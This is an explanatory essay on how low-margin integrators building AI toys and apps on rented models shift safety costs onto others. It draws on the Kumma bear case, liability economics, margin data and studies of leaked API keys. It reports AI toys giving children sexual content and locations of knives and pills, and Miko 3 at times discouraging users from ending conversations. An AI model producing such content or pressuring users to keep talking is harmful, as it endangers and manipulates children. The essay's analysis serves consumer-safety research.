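# Safety externalities from low-cost companies that build on AI models

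## How products are built on rented AI models, and who bears the cost when they fail

Most companies that sell AI products rent the underlying model, because training a large one takes more money and computing power than nearly any of them has. A handful of model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train large language models (programs that generate text in response to text) and sell access to them. A much larger number of companies, called integrators, build software around these models and sell it under their own brands, as products such as tutoring apps or talking toys.

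Renting a model makes an AI product cheap to launch, but it also splits responsibility for the product between at least two companies, one of which may be tiny. When the product does harm, the integrator may pay for only a small part of the damage, while users, bystanders, the provider and other AI companies bear the rest. Economists call costs that fall on others externalities. The worry is greatest with low-cost integrators, because their gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, here mostly fees to the provider) leaves little to spend on safety testing.

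### From the question to the answer

An integrator's software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that carries requests to the provider's computers and answers back. When a child speaks to a talking toy, for example, the toy sends the recording over Wi-Fi to a server, where software turns the speech into text. The integrator's software then assembles a request. The request starts with written instructions, called the system prompt, which might tell the model to play a cheerful bear, keep to short sentences and avoid certain subjects. It then includes the conversation so far, because a model by itself keeps no memory between requests. The integrator can also add other data, such as the child's name or the text of a story.

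The provider runs the model on all of this and returns a reply. The integrator may pass the reply through a filter that blocks unsuitable text, and then software turns it into speech for the toy to play. Providers generally charge by the amount of text going in and coming out, so a long conversation costs the integrator more than a short one. Some products also give the model tools, which let it request actions such as looking up an order or sending an email. The integrator's software carries out these requests, so a bad reply can lead to a wrong action as well as bad text.

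Most AI toys send data to AI companies over the internet and receive the responses back, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. The blog post *AI Teddy Bears* describes a $70 bear named Witpaw, whose buyer found a small computer, a speaker and a battery inside, but no AI model. A phone app showed the chat history and the facts the system had stored about the user. The app also had a box for rewriting the system prompt, but the buyer's changes had no effect.

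A company needs few people to sell something like this. Using LinkedIn and company websites, the same blogger estimated that two well-known makers of AI toys had two to ten employees each. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the yearly toy-safety report of the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), puts the number of AI toy companies in China alone at over 1,500.

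### Who controls what, and who can see it

| | Decides | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How to train the model; the rules for using it; whether an account stays open | The text that passes through its API and the account that sent it | The finished product, its advertising, the age of the person using it |
| Integrator | Which model to rent; the instructions, data, tools and filters; whom to sell to | The whole product, and the conversations if it keeps logs | The model's training data and inner workings |
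| Buyer | Whether to buy; sometimes a few settings | Whatever replies he or she happens to hear | The instructions, the filters, the testing, often the name of the model |

A model provider may not know which products use its model. Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, advertises a talking rabbit for small children as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told a reporter that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). Alilo may buy access through a middleman or under another name, or the advertisement may be wrong. OpenAI said it was investigating, which means it could not tell from its own records whether the toy used its model.

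OpenAI told PIRG that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations of its policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe". PIRG could not establish whether toy companies have to use those tools, or whether they do. PIRG later signed up for several accounts with AI providers and found that the providers asked little before opening them.

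### Why a tested model can still be unsafe in a product

A provider tests its model for the uses and users it has in mind. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13 and confirmed to PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it lets other companies build children's products on them. An answer that is harmless for an adult, such as where people usually keep kitchen knives, can be dangerous for a four-year-old. A model can therefore pass all of its provider's tests and still give unsafe answers when an integrator builds it into a product for different users.

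The integrator also affects how long people talk to the model. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and a toy sold as a companion encourages long interactions. Small engineering choices matter a good deal here. Miko 3, a $199 robot, retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next when PIRG tested it, so a conversation had little chance to drift. This makes the robot safer, though Murray and colleagues point out that it probably also makes it duller.

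Other faults come from parts of the product outside the language model. The Miko 3 robot sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", short for a shooting game for players 17 and over. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot explained how players of that game taunt each other, even though the user's age was set to five. The error came from the speech recognition that feeds the language model, so testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

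An integrator can also make a product stricter than the underlying model. PIRG found that Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio (unrelated to the AI model of the same name), refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, but Curio does not disclose which model it uses. The evidence therefore suggests but does not establish that the two toys ran on the same model and differed only in what each company built around it.

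### The Kumma bear

Kumma, a plush teddy bear with a speaker zipped inside, did worst in those tests. The Singapore company FoloToy sold it for $99 and was about to introduce a $4.90 monthly subscription. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose other models through a web page. FoloToy gave no age range for it.

PIRG bought four AI toys for its report of 13 November 2025 but could fully test only three, because the fourth could not hold an internet connection. On its default setting, the toy bear Kumma listed likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it often advised the user to ask an adult. When set to use a model from the French company Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Some press accounts attribute all the dangerous-object answers to Mistral's model, but PIRG attributes only the match-lighting steps to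 it. The sexual material came from GPT-4o, in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. A researcher would raise one sexual topic, and the bear's replies would become more explicit and introduce topics the researcher had not mentioned.

PIRG's testers were adults trying to find the toy's limits. PIRG acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and that the toy's replies varied between attempts, so its results were a sample. They show what the toy could do, but not how often it did so with children at home.

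OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," it said in a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, according to Futurism, but then stopped selling all its products. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company was conducting an internal safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025). FoloToy has since said that it paused sales by choice, not because regulators required it to.

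Before the end of November, FoloToy announced that it was resuming sales after what it called a full week of review and testing. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* remarked that this was a quick audit, with the holiday season approaching. The price was still $99. In December, PIRG tested the bear again and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. FoloToy quotes PIRG's phrase "better behaved" as outside validation. The retest is some evidence of improvement, but by then the company had read PIRG's report and knew which subjects the testers would try.

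It is unclear which model Kumma now uses. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported in late November, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. On its product page, however, FoloToy presents Coze as an option that lets owners upload their own bot. The page is undated and names no default model, so AFP may have mistaken the option for the default, or the page may have changed. In the same week, Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 in the menu owners use to choose a model, but neither FoloToy nor OpenAI would confirm that OpenAI had restored access. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* says only that its toys do not rely on a single model provider by default.

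When PIRG took the matter up again in March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* gives three possible explanations: FoloToy's claim was false, it had opened a new account under another name, or it was using one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. Nothing that PIRG, FoloToy or OpenAI has published shows which is correct, so a parent could not have found out which model was talking to their child.

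### What counts as a safety externality

A safety externality occurs when unsafe behaviour causes a loss to someone other than the company that could have prevented it, and nobody makes that company pay for it. This excludes losses unrelated to unsafe behaviour and losses that come back to the company through damages, refunds or a lower price. Where two companies could each have prevented the harm, as FoloToy and OpenAI arguably could have, the definition has to be applied to each separately.

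Kumma illustrates three different costs, although PIRG's tests recorded no injury and the harms to people described here are hypothetical. One is harm to someone outside the sale, the textbook externality. Suppose a child follows the toy's match-lighting instructions and starts a fire that spreads to the flat next door. The neighbour bought nothing from FoloToy and had no say in whether the toy came into the building. Better information for toy buyers would help the neighbour only incidentally, since a parent choosing a bear has little reason to pay extra for a neighbour's safety.

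The child is technically outside the sale too, because the parent pays. But most parents weigh a danger to their child at least as heavily as one to themselves, so a parent who knew the risk would refuse the toy or insist on a better one. The problem is that the parent may not know. Economists call a product's quality hidden when the seller knows, or could find out, something about it that the buyer cannot judge before paying, and sometimes not even afterwards. "If a toy breaks, we know it right away," Teresa Murray of PIRG said in ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*. But a bad conversation with a chatbot may leave no trace that a parent would notice.

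Several things make it hard for buyers to judge the quality of an AI toy. Kumma's worst replies appeared only in long conversations, which buyers cannot try out in a shop. A letter to toy companies on the website of Fairplay (2026), a child-advocacy group, says that firms disclose too little about their models, testing and guardrails. FoloToy promises "multiple safety filters" in its online shop, but buyers cannot check them. Sellers' claims about which model a toy uses may also be unreliable. NBC News reported that PIRG found more than twenty toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's systems, but some of the advertisements misspelled the product names or claimed Google's systems as well. *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) warns that a toy can change after purchase, so a bear bought in November may be different by February. FoloToy made its own repairs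 through the cloud, and a careless update could reach toys the same way.

A company has less reason to test its product for safety if customers cannot tell whether it has done so. For example, a hypothetical company has 5,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and an accident would do them $5 million of uncompensated harm in total. Testing costs $60,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. This reduces the expected harm from $250,000 a year ($50 per subscriber) to $50,000 ($10 per subscriber). Subscribers who knew these figures and valued the risk at its expected harm would pay up to $40 a year more for the tested product. Testing costs only $12 a year per subscriber, so both the company and its subscribers could benefit. But if subscribers cannot tell the tested product from the untested one, they will pay the same for either, and testing leaves the company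 $12 a year worse off per subscriber.

A toy's failure can also hurt the company that supplies its AI model and rival toymakers. Press coverage of Kumma named OpenAI alongside FoloToy, and Futurism noted that the suspension could bring more pressure on OpenAI to police its customers, just as it was entering a partnership with the toymaker Mattel. A year later, PIRG tested seven chatbot toys, and two gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reported that consumer advocates responded by urging states to ban AI toys for children altogether. Such a ban would affect the makers of all seven toys, including those that didn't give explicit answers.

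This damage to other toy makers is an externality only to the extent that their toys are safer than parents now believe. If parents learned something true about AI toys in general from Kumma, the sales that other makers lose are a correction. Curio and Miko had better guardrails than FoloToy in 2025, but some of the suspicion was fair, because Miko 3 also suggested where to look for matches and at times discouraged researchers from ending a conversation.

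### Why losing customers to a cheaper rival does not count

A toymaker that tests its bears carefully and charges $120 may lose customers to a competitor that charges $99. The loss could close the company, but it is a pecuniary externality, which is economists' term for an effect on others that works only through prices, and not a safety externality. The competitor gains the sales that the careful company loses, and buyers save $21 per bear. Counting such losses as harm would mean that every company that finds a cheaper way to make something is doing wrong.

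If the rival is cheaper because it skipped the testing, there is a safety externality, which consists of harms such as a burnt flat or a frightened child. The careful company loses sales because nobody charges the rival for those harms, so counting the lost sales as part of the externality would count the same fault twice. The lost sales still matter because they put pressure on the careful company to stop testing.

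Reputational damage can look like price competition because both can reduce a company's sales, but they affect buyers differently. A parent who switches to a cheaper bear of equal quality benefits. If a parent instead gives up on AI toys after reading about Kumma, even though a safe one was available and worth its price, both the parent and the maker of the safe toy lose out. Unlike sales lost to a cheaper competitor, these losses are not another seller's gain.

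### Two hard cases

The definition of an externality is less clear when the buyer knows the risk and accepts it. For example, an adult hobbyist might read PIRG's report, buy a Kumma anyway, load a home-made chatbot onto it and keep it on a desk. If the bear produces something obscene, FoloToy pays no damages, but the harm to the hobbyist is better not counted as an externality. Someone who understands a risk will pay less for the product or not buy it, so the seller has already borne the cost through a lower price or a lost sale. If the hobbyist finds the prospect funny and pays full price, there is no harm to count.

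This reasoning holds only if the buyer knows roughly how large the risk is, which nobody can learn from a warning in the terms of service that AI can make mistakes. A buyer also cannot accept a risk on behalf of other people. If the hobbyist gives the bear to a nephew, neither the boy nor his neighbours have agreed to the risk.

An integrator that pays in full for every harm it does creates no safety externality, even if its product hurts people badly, because the term describes who ends up with the cost. Such a company would have a strong financial reason to find out how dangerous its product was.

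But paying in full is a hard condition to meet. The company would have to pay for harm that nobody traces to the toy, such as harm from a conversation the child never mentions, and for the undeserved damage to other companies' reputations. It would also need enough money. If the invented company above owns $200,000 in assets and causes its $5 million accident, without insurance it can pay at most $200,000, whatever a court orders. The victims bear the other $4.8 million, 96% of the harm, unless someone else pays.

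## When a company with thin margins will pay for safety testing

The $200,000 limit on what the invented company can pay after an accident also affects how careful it is beforehand. A company deciding whether to test its product compares the yearly cost of testing with the losses that testing is likely to save it, and it has no financial reason to count harm it will never have to pay for.

### The most that a company can lose

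A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out the consequences. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm an accident does. Each extra dollar of care makes an accident less likely, but by less than the dollar before. The total cost to everyone is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimises this sum. But a company whose assets, y, are smaller than h never pays more than y for an accident. If it is neutral towards risk, it minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it spends too little. Shavell proved that a company takes no care if its assets are below a certain threshold,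 and that above this threshold its care rises with its assets.

The invented company has a simpler choice of whether to test. Spending $60,000 on testing would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million accident from 5% to 1%, preventing $200,000 of expected harm. But the company has only $200,000 to lose, so the same reduction in risk would save it only $8,000. A company with less than $1.5 million to lose ($60,000 divided by 0.04) saves money by skipping the tests, whether an accident would do $5 million of harm or $500 million.

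This arithmetic assumes that victims always trace the harm to the product and win in court. If they succeeded only half the time, testing would save the company $4,000 a year, and the company would need $3 million at stake before testing paid for itself.

Whether a company tests also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because a company that takes enough care escapes liability. Suppose a court would accept the $60,000 of testing as enough. Testing would then remove the whole 5% chance of losing what the company has, so it would be worth the cost once the company had $1.2 million at stake. A company with $200,000 would still skip the tests, since 5% of $200,000 is only $10,000.

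In Shavell's model, care is an effort that doesn't reduce a company's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) re-examines this assumption. Testing costs money, so a company that pays for it has less left for victims to claim. This makes testing slightly more attractive, but in the example it lowers the $1.5 million threshold by only $15,000.

A judgment-proof company may also enter a business that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. With API fees of $15 per subscriber a month, the invented company earns $20,000 a year without testing. If it tested, it would lose $40,000 a year, and the remaining 1% chance of an accident would still mean $50,000 a year in expected harm. Leaving aside the provider's profit on its fees, even the tested product is worth selling only if subscribers value it at least $90,000 a year more than they pay for it, or $1.50 each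 a month. They would have to value the untested product much more than that, because its expected harm is $250,000 a year.

### Future profits as a bond

After a serious accident, the company could lose its customers as well as its assets. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest without the courts. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but if a seller cheats one buyer, all the others find out and none trusts it with such a purchase again. A seller can therefore make a one-time gain by delivering something worse than it promised, or it can keep its customers and continue earning from them. It stays honest only if those future profits are worth more to it today than the gain from cheating.

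The future profits act as a bond, a deposit that the seller forfeits by breaking its promise. But if competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest seller earns nothing above its costs and has nothing to forfeit. Klein and Leffler conclude that every seller would then cheat, so buyers who want quality must pay more than it costs to produce. They quote Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than workmen of equal or greater skill because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

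The gross margin affects the size of the bond. The invented company's 5,000 subscribers pay it $1.2 million a year, and its costs other than API fees are $280,000. If API fees are $15 per subscriber a month, they total $900,000 a year and the company keeps $20,000. If they are $4, they total $240,000 and it keeps $680,000. A profit that continues indefinitely is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate. At 20%, a high rate that allows for the many ways a young company can fail, the business is worth $100,000 in the first case and $3.4 million in the second.

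The table shows what this means for testing if an accident would end the business. The middle row is the break-even point.

| API fee per subscriber a month | Gross margin | Yearly profit before testing | Value of future profits | At stake, including $200,000 of assets | Expected yearly saving from testing | Worth $60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 25% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $12,000 | No |
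| $11 | 45% | $260,000 | $1.3 million | $1.5 million | $60,000 | Break-even |
| $4 | 80% | $680,000 | $3.4 million | $3.6 million | $144,000 | Yes |

The product and its danger are the same in every row. Accounting for the cost of testing in later years, and for the fact that a company can be ruined only once, raises the break-even margin from 45% to about 51% but doesn't change the decisions in the top and bottom rows. Because the inputs are invented, neither figure is an estimate of the margin at which real companies start testing.

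Much depends on whether an accident would end the business. Klein and Leffler assume that every buyer hears about the cheating, that nobody forgets it and that the seller cannot start again under a new name. FoloToy's return to the market within weeks suggests that a toymaker can survive very bad publicity, although that case involved no reported injury. If an accident cost the company with $4 fees only its assets and one month's profit, it would lose about $257,000. Testing would then reduce its expected losses by about $10,000 a year, which is less than the tests cost, so it would skip them despite its 80% margin.

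The owners' time horizon matters for the same reason. If they expected the business to last only two more years, perhaps because a better model would soon make it obsolete, the future profits at $4 fees would be worth about $1.04 million instead of $3.4 million. Testing would then save just under $50,000 a year, which is again too little to justify it.

A company with a thin margin may still pay for testing if it is large. A company that paid the same $15 fees but had ten times the subscribers, costs and assets would have a gross margin of 25% and $3 million at stake. If testing still cost $60,000 and reduced the risk by the same amount, it would save the company $120,000 a year. Much of the cost of testing a product does not depend on how many people use it, so thin margins are most likely to discourage testing at companies that are also small.

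Investments that a company cannot resell can also serve as a bond. Klein and Leffler include advertising among them, since money spent on a brand is lost if buyers abandon it. An integrator that rents a model avoids one very large investment of this kind, so it is easier to start but has less to lose.

### How thin the margins are

Most published figures on margins come from investors and cover software companies, most of them much larger than a toymaker with ten employees. In December 2025, the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed about 300 executives, mostly in the United States and at companies with less than $100 million in revenue. According to Upstarts Media's *Startups Are Learning What AI Profits Look Like* (2026), companies selling AI applications reported an average gross margin of 33% for 2024 and 38% for 2025, and projected 45% for 2026. The best conventional software subscription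 companies have gross margins above 80%.

ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), based on a later survey, covers AI products in general and gives higher figures of 45% for 2025, a projected 53% for 2026, and a projected 59% for 2027. The executives surveyed supplied these numbers themselves.

Gross margins vary widely among AI companies. SaaStr, a publication for founders of business software companies, cites 2025 data from the venture capital firm Bessemer in which the fastest-growing AI companies averaged gross margins of about 25%, with many below zero, while steadier ones averaged closer to 60%. Margins can also change quickly. The coding company Replit's rose from minus 14% at the start of 2025 to a reported 36% late in the year.

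Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, had a gross margin of about 50% at the start of 2026 and minus 50% by June, after customers began using its AI agents much more heavily. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, takes these figures from Bloomberg, which cited a person familiar with the matter. In August, Harvey released its own model, built on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. After this and other changes to how Harvey used AI, its margin turned positive again.

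Reported margins also depend on accounting. The Information found that some startups record part of the cost of running models as marketing, which raises their gross margin without changing their total loss. Its example was the coding company Cursor, whose gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026. Forecasts in this industry also seem unreliable. Only months earlier, SaaStr had cited Cursor as a company that escaped the pressure on margins by building its own model, and had repeated a projection that its margin would rise from 74% to 85% by 2027.

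Fewer figures come from listed companies themselves. The website company Wix (2026) reported in August that Base44, its service for building apps with AI, had started the year with a gross margin near zero. Wix forecast a margin of about 60% for the second half, mainly because Base44 had begun using its own model. Both figures are based on adjusted accounting.

Some investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argue that thin margins are temporary. The firm notes that critics once complained about thin margins at Amazon and Netflix too. In its view, AI companies can restore their margins by limiting the heaviest users, sending easy requests to cheaper models and selling more expensive plans to businesses. Competition among model providers also keeps model prices down. The firm invests in such companies and so has an interest in this conclusion, though it concedes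 that low margins will sometimes put a company out of business.

The recoveries at Harvey, Replit and Base44 support this view, but prices have moved in both directions. The Information reported in an earlier article that access to a model as good as GPT-4 had become more than 85% cheaper since early 2023, but that providers could still charge far more for their newest models. Newer models may also produce more text for the same task. SaaStr cites a comparison in which one model used 603 tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for, and a simpler model used 60.

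Prices for the most capable models rose further in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April at twice the API price of GPT-5.4 (Willison, 2026, *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*). In March, the head of the AI company Writer had predicted in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* that providers would raise prices as they went public. Computing costs are rising too. Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, calculates that new long-term contracts at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, cost more than twice the average for its existing capacity. Whether integrators can pass such increases on depends on how much their customers need the product.

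Margins thus seem to be recovering at many software companies, but the best-documented recoveries involved building a model, which a very small integrator can rarely afford. Such a company can rent an older or smaller model instead, and a talking bear hardly needs the most capable one. But every conversation adds to the API bill, and a toy sold once for $99 brings in no further revenue unless its maker also charges a subscription, as FoloToy planned to. A company with a thin margin is also very exposed to price changes. At $15 a subscriber, an increase of just over 2% in API fees would wipe out the invented company's profit.

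### Why a careful company can be undercut

Testing costs the invented company $1 per subscriber a month. When it pays API fees of $15, it makes only 33 cents of profit per subscriber, so it would have to raise its price from $20 to $21 to recover the full cost of testing. A rival that skips the tests can keep charging $20. Subscribers who cannot tell the two products apart will choose the cheaper one, leaving the company that tests with fewer customers to share the cost. With 4,000 subscribers, testing would cost $1.25 each.

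With $4 fees, the company earns $11.33 per subscriber a month and could easily afford the dollar. But if rivals can rent the same model for $4, they can also charge less than $20. In a separate post on companies that resell access to models, Tunguz argues that customers compare an integrator's price with the provider's own, so a simple mark-up shrinks towards zero. He thinks integrators can protect their margins by charging for results, such as each customer complaint resolved, or by cutting their costs in ways that rivals cannot easily copy.

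If competition pushed the price below $13 while fees stayed at $4, the invented company would no longer find testing worthwhile. At $13, it would still make $260,000 a year, with a gross margin of 69%. The break-even margin in the table was only 45% because the company charged $20 in that case. The decision depends on how many dollars the company stands to lose, so gross margin is only a rough guide.

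In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers know what a good product costs to make, so they can infer from a suspiciously low price that the seller has little to lose by cheating. A parent choosing between a $99 bear and a $120 bear doesn't know what either company pays for its AI model, and so can't tell whether the cheaper bear comes from a careless company or a more efficient one.

Cheaper models may not solve this problem. *How AI Applications Earn Their Premium* (Erten, 2026) observes that lower costs can improve an application's margin, while more capable models make parts of the application easier to replace. An integrator could therefore earn more per subscriber but expect fewer years of profit, so the value of its bond would be uncertain.

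### Whether thin margins are really the cause

The claim that thin margins cause companies to skip testing depends on four premises: useful tests cost a company more than they save it, its customers don't insist on testing, the people who run and finance it have little more to lose than the company itself, and companies with wider margins are more willing to test.

Useful tests may cost less than assumed, because an integrator can automate some of them. It can have one AI model play a child who keeps bringing up knives or sex, and a second model grade the replies. This costs API fees and some staff time. The hypothetical company with $15 fees would pay up to $12,000 a year for tests that cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. It would also pay $5,000 for a weaker set that cut the chance to 3%, since the expected saving would be $6,000. If the weaker set cut the chance only to 4%, the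 expected saving would be $3,000 and the company would not buy it. A thin margin therefore better explains why a company tests too little than why it doesn't test at all.

Cheap tests also miss some failures. A set of single questions would probably not have found Kumma's worst replies, which came only in long conversations, and text-only tests would miss speech-recognition errors like Miko 3's. A company that uses several models also has to test its product with each of them, and the companies in ICONIQ's survey used 3.3 on average. Sending easy requests to cheaper models, one of the remedies a16z recommends, can therefore improve a company's margin but increase the testing it needs.

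Business customers can make testing pay even when margins are thin. Suppose an employer will buy 500 subscriptions from the invented company only if it sees test results. With $15 fees, the order would add $30,000 a year to gross profit, so two such orders would cover the cost of testing. A parent buying one toy has no such bargaining power. Business customers may also be more profitable. Newcomer reported that Cursor's biggest losses came from individual developers who used their subscriptions very heavily, while its business plans had far better margins. So if companies with high margins do turn out to test more, the reason may be their customers rather than their margins. However, business customers mainly protect themselves and may not ask about dangers to bystanders.

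Investors may have much more at stake than a company's current profit suggests. Harvey is valued at $15.6 billion, although its gross margin was minus 50% in June. The Information reported that SpaceX had an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Those prices reflect expected future profits, which an accident could destroy. If investors valued the invented company at $5 million despite its $20,000 profit, testing would reduce their expected loss by $200,000 a year, and they should want the company to pay for it. The argument that thin margins deter testing is therefore weak for startups with wealthy backers, and much stronger for a small toymaker that depends on its sales revenue.

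Even wealthy backers have limited reason to care about safety, because they can lose only what they have invested, however many people the product hurts. A venture capital fund also expects many of its companies to fail for ordinary reasons, and may care more about how fast a company grows than about a four-point change in the risk of an accident.

Founders may test because they care about their own reputations or do not want to hurt children. Klein and Leffler exclude these motives by assuming that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. A founder of the company with $15 fees would have to value a clear conscience and a good name at $48,000 a year to cover the gap between what testing costs and what it saves. Many people might feel that strongly about a child's safety. But testing would turn the company's $20,000 profit into a $40,000 loss, and its assets would be gone in five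 years. With margins this thin, even a founder who wants to test cannot afford to keep doing it, and would have to raise prices, find new money or close the business.

Large companies can also be judgment-proof. Shavell's examples are drugs with harmful side effects and spoiled food, which could lead to liability that exhausts even a large company's assets. The theory therefore predicts that a company of any size or margin will take too little care when the harm it could cause is much greater than what it can lose.

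Wider margins do not guarantee testing either. Only 21% of the companies in ICONIQ's survey tested their products by trying to make them fail, although the average gross margin was 45% in 2025. The published summary does not show whether the companies that tested had higher margins than the rest.

Companies with thin margins still spend on improvements that customers will notice. SaaStr describes a company with $100 million in yearly revenue that planned to spend another $6 million on running AI models to get ahead of its competitors, which would cost it six points of margin. Testing would cost the invented company 5% of its revenue. If a company will give up six points of margin for a better product but nothing for a safer one, it is because its customers can't see the added safety.

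A company also won't necessarily spend a wider margin on safety. When Wix announced the improvement at Base44, it said that lower AI costs would let it market the service more aggressively. EconoTimes' *Wix Trims 2026 Free Cash Flow Margin Outlook to Near 16%* (2026) reports that by November, Wix was spending so much on sales and marketing for Base44 that it had to lower its forecast for the cash the whole company would generate that year.

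## What is known about how much testing these companies do

Outsiders rarely see a company test its product, so researchers have read what companies publish about their tests, or looked in finished products for faults that a test could have caught. Both methods are indirect and can underestimate how much a company tests, because it may not disclose its tests, and sensible tests don't catch every fault.

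### What the makers of AI agents publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews public information about 30 AI agents, chosen from 95 candidates. These agents are products that carry out tasks such as filling in forms or updating customer records with little supervision. The researchers looked for 45 items of information on each agent, eight of them about safety. They read documentation, websites and papers, and tried some products through demos, but ran no safety tests of their own.

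The 2025 AI Agent Index found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents it covered, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a system and what it found. Those four, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, were all made by companies that train their own models. No company that builds on other companies' models had published one. Almost all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault in one model could affect many products at once.

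If a company publishes nothing about its testing, that is weak evidence that it tests little. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found nothing public, and "None" only where they could confirm that something did not exist. The software company HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents, but published neither the method nor the results. A company may keep results private because they could help attackers or people who want to sue it, but a company with good results has some reason to advertise them. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

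The index also leaves out most small integrators. To qualify, an agent needed either a great deal of public interest, such as 10,000 online searches, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or had joined certain industry safety or transparency initiatives. It also had to handle general tasks, which ruled out talking toys and most tutoring apps.

Among the companies it does cover, the wealthy ones did not always publish safety information. Agents sold to businesses, whose makers include Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, lacked public information on 66% of the safety items, compared with 44% for chat agents.

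### Leaked credentials in iPhone apps

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied mostly much smaller products in *Mind your key*. They checked 444 free iPhone apps that use language models, looking for one kind of fault, which lets a stranger use the model at the developer's expense.

An API key is a long password that identifies an integrator to a model provider, which bills the key's owner for each request. If the integrator's app sends the key from the user's phone, anyone who installs the app can read the key and use it elsewhere. It is safer to keep the key on the integrator's server, which checks each request from the app before passing it to the provider.

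The researchers found 5,619 suitable apps in the US App Store in October 2025 and drew a random sample of 1,092. Student evaluators removed those that would not run, required payment up front or had no working AI feature, which left 444. A tester then sent a message from each app while a computer recorded the phone's internet traffic. The researchers re-sent the recorded request from the computer with a different, harmless message. If the model answered, they counted the app as exploitable.

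Gao and colleagues found that 282 of the apps they tested, or 64%, were exploitable. In 54, the API key was readable. In another 92, the key was safely on a server, but the server answered anyone who contacted it. The remaining 136 used a token, a temporary pass that the server issues to the app, and the token still worked when the researchers reused it. These cases are less clearly faults, since an app has to give its user's phone some kind of pass, and Gao and colleagues rate them as less serious. Excluding them leaves 146 exploitable apps, a third of those tested.

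When a developer's credential leaks, the developer is billed for every request made with it. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which attackers stole keys from a web app and could have cost its owner more than $46,000 a day. At that rate, the invented company would lose its $200,000 of assets in under five days. If it failed to pay the rest of its bill, the provider would bear that loss.

Up to that point, the company that could have prevented the loss also bears it, so a leaked key is not a safety externality. The theory that companies skip tests because others bear the harm therefore does not explain these leaks well. The developers missed a fault that could cost them money, though they could have found it with a phone, free software and one test message. Gao and colleagues think many developers do not know how to set up access securely, which seems a better explanation. Some may also have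 guessed, perhaps correctly, that nobody would steal from an obscure app.

The researchers notified the developers of all 282 apps and repeated the original requests 90 days later. This time 78 apps (28%) refused, 66 (23%) still answered and 83 could not be reached. The other 55 returned errors or a message that they had received too many requests. The 72% that the paper's abstract describes as still exploitable includes every app that did not explicitly refuse, even those that had shut down.

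Even 28% may overstate how many developers repaired the fault. In 51 of the 78 apps, the server rejected an expired token, which could have happened without any action by the developer. The other 27 were clearly repaired, 15 by cancelling exposed keys and 12 by adding a check to an open server. Those 27 are 18% of the 146 more serious cases.

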